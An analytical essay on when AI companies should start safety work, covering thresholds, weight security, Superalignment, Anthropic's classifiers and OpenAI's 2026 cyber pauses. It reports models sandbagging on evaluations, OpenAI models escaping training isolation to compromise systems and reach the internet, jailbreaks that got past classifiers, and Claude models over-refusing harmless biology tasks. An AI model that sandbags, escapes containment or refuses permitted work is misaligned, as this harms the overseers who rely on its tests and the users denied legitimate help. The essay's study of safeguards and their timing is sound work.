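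The full tests measure how close a model is to a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards. For each critical level, Google DeepMind sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer examination and a response plan. In April 2026 the company also added "tracked capability levels" for less severe dangers. One covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out serious harm to human control.

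Google DeepMind can test more often or lower the alert thresholds if progress speeds up and the safety margin becomes too small. This is an advantage over a fixed number, which would go out of date as growth changed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has adjusted in time. Google DeepMind can also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff conclude the model is still far from dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar. Such corrections are sometimes right, since a cautious test will give false alarms, but a company under pressure to release a model has an obvious reason to conclude that its test was too cautious. Publishing the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change would let outsiders judge whether it was justified.

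The companies also differ on whether rivals' models should affect these decisions. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out using the existence of dangerous language models from other companies as a reason to lower a model's safety level. Google DeepMind may consider whether a similar public model has weak safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. That reasoning is correct for a single release, but if every company follows it, each can justify safeguards as weak as the weakest in the industry.

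Warning tests can also fail if models recognise them and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses this in its assessment of weapons risks. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. A wider safety margin would not help by itself, because a model that hides an ability may show no improvement as it approaches the threshold.

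### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have to decide which companies a law covers before anyone has tested their models, and so far they have relied mainly on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

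Both numbers date from 2023. The EU's threshold was slightly below most outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute, so it would cover the most capable models of the time. A US executive order that October used 10^26, which was probably more than any developer had used by then. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the threshold.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, but probably only a few had passed 10^26. Training compute for the largest models is growing 4.2-fold a year, so the frontier moves from one threshold to the other in about 19 months.

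As hardware gets cheaper, smaller developers can reach the threshold too. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^25 operations then costs about $19 million. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, the same run will cost less than $4 million four years later. A threshold meant for a few of the world's largest companies could then cover a well-funded university project.

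Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they can bring a dangerous model below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 25 months. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active weights, on about 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25, so the EU's presumption applied to it but not to V3, which matched or beat it on most benchmarks.

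California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the training total, so a developer cannot escape the law by moving work out of the main run. But neither law counts the compute that people use to run the finished model, which weakens the thresholds further. As in Anthropic's sample tasks, ten attempts can raise a 10% success rate to 65% without adding to the training total, provided a program can recognise the right answer.

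OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds. This makes sense for a company that can test its own models, but a regulator usually can't test every model on the market and needs some way to decide which ones to examine.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so the authorities can get notice months before there is a model to test. The calculation takes little effort, and the threshold exempts the many developers whose models are far too small to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler think tests of what a model can do, rather than compute alone, should determine which safeguards it needs.

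The defence of a compute threshold as a first filter is convincing as long as the filter leads to further checks and somebody keeps it up to date. If it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it is not dangerous enough to be classed as a systemic risk.

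Keeping the number up to date is harder, because cheaper chips are a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. In California, a state department must review the definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. By then, the leading models will be more than three years newer than those lawmakers had in mind when they chose 10^26. If training compute has kept growing about 4.2-fold a year, the largest training runs will use about 70 times as much as they did in 2023, and a threshold that was once above every known model will be well below the leading ones.

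## Choosing which safety work to start now

When a test gives a year's warning of a dangerous ability, a company can still build a safeguard that takes eight months. It cannot put up a secure building or wait for a new kind of chip in that time, so it has to start such work before any warning. It also has a limited number of researchers and must decide how many should prepare for dangers that may be two years away and how many for dangers that may be ten.

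### What the work has to wait for

Researchers can do a good deal of safety work on the models they already have. Jan Leike, who was then starting a safety team at OpenAI, described one such experiment in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Researchers train a model to deceive people, then check whether their methods detect the deception. They give the model a harmless secret goal, such as getting someone to say a particular phrase, so that nobody gets hurt if it succeeds.

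Researchers can also use existing models to study problems they expect with later ones. People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, a situation nobody can yet study directly. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Leike's team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. The weaker model is an imperfect substitute for a human supervisor because it makes different mistakes.

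Some work has to wait for stronger models. Leike's team wanted AI to do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The team tried GPT-4 and found it wasn't capable enough to be useful. Until a better model arrived, the researchers could prepare tasks and tests for it but could not learn much about how well it would do the research.

Construction, hiring and government approval take about as long with more capable models as with less capable ones. If a company needs a building in January 2029 and construction takes three years, it should have started in January 2026. If it needs a misuse filter by the same date and the filter takes six months to build, it could start in July 2028. The company has to start the building first even if the filter is more important.

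### Protecting model weights

Some of the slowest safety work protects a model's weights from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, not on staff computers |
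| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for any work with the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts it consulted mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

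RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending much on the next, but it advises a company that has to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early, alongside the easier ones. The leading AI companies are probably in this position. Lisa Thiergart, who works on SL5, estimated in a talk called *Security* that most of them were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though they do not publish their progress.

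Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that companies must plan years in advance. The group wants a company to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding that it needs to. A company could put up a shielded building now and adopt the most disruptive working rules only when a model is dangerous enough to justify them.

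Chips are harder to prepare. An SL5 chip would have to keep the weights secret even from the computer it is plugged into. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip.

The size of a model's weights gives some protection against theft. Suppose a model has 1.8 trillion weights of one byte each. A thief could copy them in three minutes over a connection of 10 gigabytes a second. If hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying them would take 21 days, and security staff would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

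The limit would also slow down the company's own researchers, and RAND's experts argued about whether it could work without seriously harming legitimate use. The draft standard would require large data transfers between sites to be made on encrypted disks. That might rule out training one model across several clusters, which is how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. A company that wants SL5 in 2029 may therefore have to choose soon between one very large site and several smaller ones.

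It also needs people it can trust. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a leading state's spies, or whether it would need government help. An essay for the American think tank IFP, written by the researcher who led RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Companies can ask for such an effort now, but they cannot set its schedule.

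Even the task force's target date may be too late. The task force is mainly concerned about a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models other states would badly want to steal. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, notes that OpenAI thinks full automation might be possible within 18 months, or by about March 2028. If it happens then, protection ready at the end of 2029 would be 21 months late. Christiano's own forecast runs from several months to several years, so SL5 could also be ready in time.

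Securing a model's weights does not protect the research ideas used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can give away some research methods in a short conversation or a few lines of code. The main defence is to limit how many people know a complete method, and a company can start doing that without waiting for a new building.

### Ord's case for waiting and for starting early

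A secure building should stay useful if developers change how they train AI, but a research project may not. In a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks, such as human extinction, Ord compared the difficulty of preparing for distant dangers to nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then find that another kind was more dangerous or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. By waiting, they could have chosen a better project and used better tools.

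Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. The sooner a whole field finds out that it is working on the wrong problem, the more effort it saves. A researcher who trains early has more years to use the training, and recruiting can multiply the work done later. Ord thought that setting direction or building the field early could plausibly be worth ten times as much, though he had no data for either figure.

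Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a team that starts late cannot always catch up by hiring more people. Ord was least sure about this argument, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

When Ord wrote, the median date in a survey of experts for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and some leading researchers said 2050. He therefore recommended a decade of setting direction and building the field, followed by more research on specific dangers. That decade is over, and forecasters now expect such AI much sooner than 2040. By Ord's reasoning, the balance should have shifted far towards specific research.

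### Which arrival dates deserve priority

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then also at Oxford, gave another reason to do specific research early, which Ord added to his essay. If dangerous AI arrives soon, only people working now will have had the chance to help make it safe. There will be few of them, so each extra researcher makes more difference than if it arrives late, when many more people will have had the chance to prepare.

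Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He assumed that each doubling of the work on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work then matters in proportion to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need the answer. The value of work on early arrival, divided by the value of work on late arrival, is

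(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of arrival in that period, and n is how relevant today's work will be. "Early" meant within 20 years, and "late" meant the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and their median estimates gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though the colleagues thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

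A second version of the model, which assumed that work done today attracts more work later, made preparing for late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates also varied widely, and each came from only five to eight people. Combining the lowest estimates in the first formula gives a ratio of 0.12, and the highest give 153. The model explains well why an unlikely early date can deserve attention, but it can't be used to determine how much attention.

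Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and argues that later dates can offer at least as much leverage as earlier ones. Leverage here means how much good a given effort does if a particular date turns out to be right, however likely that date is. The paper accepts that early dates have some advantages. The field is less crowded, and people who work on AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies, an influence they could lose if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

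But a later date gives the field time to grow and understand the problem better. Effective altruism, a movement that supports a lot of AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6 over the eight years from 2027 to 2035.

Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the world would otherwise go well. Two Forethought authors guessed that, without a takeover, the world would go 29% and 54% better if AI research were automated in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By these guesses, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point if the date is 2035 would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if the date is 2027.

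The authors conclude that researchers who can start work on takeover immediately should focus on early dates, and that funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. For other problems, such as the use of AI to stage a coup, they favour dates more than ten years away. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently if they had made their guesses on another day. Their analysis is a good reason to doubt that early dates always deserve priority, but it gives little support to any particular alternative.

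In a later essay for Forethought, Ord recommends planning for a broad range of arrival dates. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that AI safety specialists already focus on it too much. They may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as training students or founding a research field. Plans for later dates should also depend less on which companies and politicians are powerful today.

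One of Ord's examples is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. To be worth writing, it would need to do at least 1.25 times as much good, before that discount, as work that has an immediate effect. For someone who thinks the chance is 70%, it would need to do 3.3 times as much. The comparison leaves out the advantage of working while the field is still small, which Ord says can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

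### Leaving unfinished research to AI

A long project may still be useful if dangerous AI arrives before people finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post from April 2025, suggests that AIs could complete the research. A half-finished theory would let people give the AIs a specific direction instead of relying on their judgement. The post especially recommends this approach for theoretical work on how ideal agents make decisions, which might take people decades to make practical.

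Readers disagreed about whether AI would ever work on such projects. One pointed out that AI companies would have to choose to devote compute to them. Another replied that outside researchers could do the work as long as one company kept selling access to a leading model. That reply was reasonable in 2025, but Anthropic's November 2026 pause in releasing new advanced models shows that access is not guaranteed.

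Another reader thought that short timelines made long-term research about ten times less useful, because the researchers could be making existing models safer instead. A mistaken theory might also lead the AI in the wrong direction. People who do not trust the AI can hardly rely on it to finish a theory of how to make AI trustworthy. The plan therefore works best for research that people can check without trusting the AI, such as a mathematical proof.

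### Dividing 100 researcher-years

Suppose a team has 100 researcher-years to divide between two projects. One improves monitoring of current models and takes two years, and the other develops a new way to train trustworthy AI and takes ten. Dangerous AI could arrive in 3, 7 or 15 years. Each doubling of the work on a project adds the same benefit, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. The table gives the benefit in invented points.

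| Dangerous AI arrives in | Two-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 | 0 |
| 7 years | 5 | 0 |
| 15 years | 0 | 10 |

The monitoring project loses value over time because developers change how they build models. The training project is worth nothing if AI arrives before the project is finished.

The team assigns the three dates probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Doubling the work on monitoring then adds 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 points on average, and doubling the work on training adds 0.4 × 10 = 4. With returns of this kind, the best plan is to divide researcher-years in proportion to these averages, so each project gets 50. If the probabilities are wrong, a different split would have been better.

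| Correct probabilities (3, 7, 15 years) | Best split (two-year / ten-year) | Researcher-years wasted by an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 50 / 50 | 0 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 76 / 24 | 14 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 22 / 78 | 15 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 95 / 5 | 39 |

The last column shows how many fewer researcher-years a team with the best split would need for the same expected benefit. In the second and third rows, the best split moves by more than 25 researcher-years, but the equal split wastes only about a seventh of the work. Being too sure of one date wastes more work. A team that was 90% certain of arrival in three years would choose the 95/5 split, and would waste 56 researcher-years if the probabilities in the first row were correct.

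If AI could take over the unfinished training project in year 7, the project might be worth 5 points per doubling at that date instead of nothing. The best split would move from 50/50 to 40/60. If the unfinished work kept only a tenth of its full value, as the sceptical reader thought, the best split would be 48/52. In this example, the dispute about handing work to AI matters less than the arrival dates.

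The team also does not have to commit all 100 researcher-years on the first day. The two-year project needs 25 people at once and will use all 50 of its researcher-years in two years. The ten-year project also has 50 researcher-years but needs only five people at a time. After two years it will have used ten, and the team can still reassign the other 40 if its forecast has changed.

### Superalignment: a research programme with a four-year deadline

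OpenAI built a research programme around its belief that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023.

Leike told Filan that four years was ambitious but possible, and soon enough for the results to be useful if AI improved quickly. He worked backwards from mid-2027. The team wanted to find out by mid-2025 which methods would make an AI trustworthy enough to do alignment research, and to have mostly finished that AI by mid-2026. The AI would then help solve the rest of the problem. If models improved too slowly for this, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If they improved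 faster, the team would have to change its plan.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it and before any of these dates, and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. OpenAI explained that it was integrating their work more deeply with its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

Six people familiar with the team gave Kahn reasons that had little to do with when superintelligence would arrive. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. That left the team without the one leader influential enough to argue for its share, although one source said the shortage had begun earlier. Leike resigned the following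 May, complaining that safety had come second to products. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then said they wanted to put more emphasis on testing models already in development. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike publicly confirmed that the team had struggled for compute.

The promise was also vague about timing. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or most of the compute in the fourth year. Leike's schedule put the hardest research in the first two years, so compute that arrived in the fourth year would have come too late for it.

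The forecast has held up fairly well. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that models now carry out research projects. Leike wanted AI to do at least 99% of the tasks in alignment research by mid-2026, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of their two- to four-hour assignments. His milestone was therefore too early, perhaps by about two years if OpenAI's latest forecast is right.

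Alignment remains unsolved. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that it was still difficult and that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Nobody can know whether the Superalignment team would have changed that, and other people at OpenAI continued to work on safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company reorganised this work again in July 2026, merging safety and research under a new vice president.

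A team planning long research should therefore also estimate how likely its organisation is to keep supporting it. In the example with 100 researcher-years, suppose each project has a 5% chance every year of losing its support and producing nothing. The two-year project then has a 90% chance of finishing and the ten-year project 60%, which moves the best split from 50/50 to 60/40 in favour of the two-year project. If the yearly chance is 20%, the best split is 86/14. A team can reduce this loss by publishing its results as it goes, so that other researchers can continue the work if the organisation stops supporting it.

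## Having safeguards ready: early and late cases

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team before any of its target dates, so nobody found out whether those dates were realistic. With a safeguard for a particular model, however, people can see whether it works by the time the model becomes dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse before it knew whether its newest model needed them. OpenAI prepared for people misusing its models in cyberattacks, but in 2026 it had to stop some training because models had already done damage during its own tests.

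### Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse

The policy Anthropic published in October 2024 required the company to work out how someone might misuse an ASL-3 model, have experts attack its safeguards, monitor for misuse, and quickly repair any weakness. These protections became compulsory once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

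Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was still far enough below this threshold, but it had improved on some of the relevant tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to protect its next top model whether or not the tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them, and it expected to have to correct them several times.

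That model, Claude Opus 4, came out on 22 May. It did clearly better than its predecessor on the weapons tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold, and noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer. Waiting for an answer would have meant delaying the model or releasing it with the old protections. Anthropic released it with the new protections and kept the option of removing them if they proved unnecessary.

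The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Staff wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. Anthropic's advisers thought an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the company concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which get past the protections on nearly any question. It did not intend the classifiers to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

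Slower, more powerful classifiers checked conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that the first ones had missed. Anthropic also offered outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access and a first version of the limit on outgoing data that RAND had recommended.

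Anthropic loosened one of the security requirements eight days before the launch, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May. Under the new version, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. ryan_greenblatt criticised the change at the time. Anthropic may have decided that the original requirement was too strict, but the timing suggests that it would otherwise have missed its own standard.

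### The cost in compute and refused requests

Sharma and colleagues tested the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) before Anthropic used it in a product. An early version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute to run. A later version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of requests refused in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic gave no figures for the version it launched in May and described the extra compute only as "moderate".

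Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, ten of them dangerous. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 0.38% of the rest turns away about 38,000 harmless requests a day, or more than 4,000 for each dangerous one it stops. That may be justified if the model can really help someone build a weapon. If it cannot yet do so, the refusals benefit neither the company nor its users.

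A company can reduce these errors by making the filter smaller or less strict, but the filter may then be easier to defeat. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers in its product might be less robust, because they were smaller than the contest's and designed to cause fewer wrongful refusals. The product's classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first.

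Anthropic's best published evidence was therefore about a larger filter for a different danger. The company also tested versions close to the final one and found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which it said it could fix.

Later versions refused fewer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. But the rate in one profession can be much higher than the average. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models could screen biological sequences for danger, which is itself a safety measure. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 38% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% and 76%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed nearly everything. The experiment does not show whether the ASL-3 classifiers or the models' own training caused the refusals. Either way, a laboratory could not have relied on the two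 larger models for this work.

### A laboratory trial that newer models overtook

In February 2026, nine months after the launch, Anthropic still could not say whether its models posed a high risk in biology, a situation it described as a "zone of ambiguity." The models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers written questions well may be little help to a beginner at a laboratory bench.

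Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but found those results ambiguous too. It did not name the trial, but it was probably the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). An industry body that includes Anthropic helped fund that work.

In that trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

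The researchers chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them.

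The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the researchers published the results on 18 February 2026. At 13-fold growth a year, effective compute would grow about fivefold in that time, using up most of the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first policy. By publication, several newer models were on sale, and the trial provided little evidence about them. A company that waits for this kind of evidence will usually have replaced the model before the results arrive.

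In hindsight, the protections may not have prevented much in their first few months, since the participants rarely succeeded even though they used Claude Opus 4 without classifiers. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have waited.

It had to decide in May, before the trial had begun, and the extra compute and refusals were small compared with the harm a biological weapon could do. Starting early also gave it months of practice before its models passed most of the quick tests.

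### OpenAI's preparations for cyber misuse

OpenAI had clearer early evidence in cybersecurity. It tested its models on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% that November, a more than eightfold rise in the odds of success in three months. Another three months at that rate would have brought the score to 96%, too close to 100% to show how dangerous the next model was.

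OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) said the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. This was a sensible way to use an uncertain forecast, because OpenAI could prepare safeguards before a test confirmed the danger. The assumption also turned out to be right, since OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

Most of the safeguards in the December plan dealt with people who might misuse a released model. OpenAI trained its models to refuse requests that would clearly help an attacker, monitored its products for suspicious activity, and hired experts to try to defeat its defences. It also planned to give vetted security specialists more access than other customers. The plan included limits on outgoing data and better-protected computer systems, but OpenAI presented these as defences against malicious people too.

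### The danger during training and testing

In 2026, OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal tests and training. In the most serious case, they compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that these models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full cyber ability. The safeguards against misuse could do little here because there was no malicious customer to block.

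OpenAI's framework had left this gap. Apart from strong security, it required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the Hugging Face incident happened. The framework recognised that a model could be dangerous before release, but it set the threshold for requiring safeguards at that stage too high.

In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) asked the company why its controls had failed. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said that capabilities had grown faster than expected but that the company also had things to improve internally. Many security experts thought basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents. The earliest of the six dated from the previous October, two months before OpenAI published its cyber plan. The company may not have recognised that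 incident's importance at the time, but faster progress cannot be the whole explanation for the failures.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, eight months after the December plan, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

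Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described wider delays. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools.

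The new monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored.

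OpenAI also began to revise the framework, which it had first published in December 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) called this an admission that the rules were out of date. OpenAI had updated them in 2025, but they were still based on the expectation that most of the danger would begin when customers got access.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). So it was satisfied with its safeguards for customers about a month after raising the alarm. But its training controls were still not good enough to keep a model in training from reaching the public internet on 20 September, and OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

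Before this incident, OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI had spent much of August strengthening its network controls, so this second failure suggests it still lacked time to test them properly.

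During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving this work to offline systems and using the company's strongest models to look for ways to escape them. The models found more weaknesses, which OpenAI could fix before a training run exposed them.

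OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a research job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August, staff could have taken up to an hour to raise an alert and decide what to do. The two times measure different steps, but an automatic stop removes much of the earlier delay.

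### What earlier monitoring would have cost

OpenAI could have started monitoring all this work in December 2025, when it began planning for High models. With a 20% overhead, monitoring would have reduced the work done with a fixed amount of compute to about 83%, a loss of about 40 days' work on the monitored jobs over eight months. The pauses in August and September lasted about 25 days in total.

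This comparison is very rough. OpenAI already monitored its main training runs, so the additional monitoring would have taken fewer resources than the comparison assumes. The pauses also affected different jobs, and the largest run waited longer than two weeks. Still, a company that counted only its own lost time could easily decide to delay the monitoring. The argument for starting earlier is much stronger if it includes the damage to Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's schedule.

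### GPT-2 and the charge of being too early

OpenAI also adopted the best-known safeguard that critics considered premature. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth of the size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

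Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that they could not check its results. The delay also gave limited protection, because by August two computer science graduates had trained a model of the same size using about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions.

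In OpenAI's defence, it called the decision an experiment from the start and admitted it might be wrong. It wanted AI researchers to discuss how to publish dangerous work before they had anything really dangerous to publish. A company can end a staged release at any time, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Outside researchers also used the nine months to study how convincing people found the model's writing and how well software could detect it.

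The lack of misuse does not prove that the delay was unnecessary, because the caution may have helped. But a copy had been available since August without causing an obvious wave of fake news, which suggests that an earlier release would have done little harm. In any case, the delay had few drawbacks apart from lasting damage to OpenAI's credibility. People could answer its later warnings by pointing out that it had once been afraid of GPT-2. That is a poor argument about a model that can break into company networks, but a company that gives an early warning has to expect it.

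### Signs that a safeguard came too early or too late

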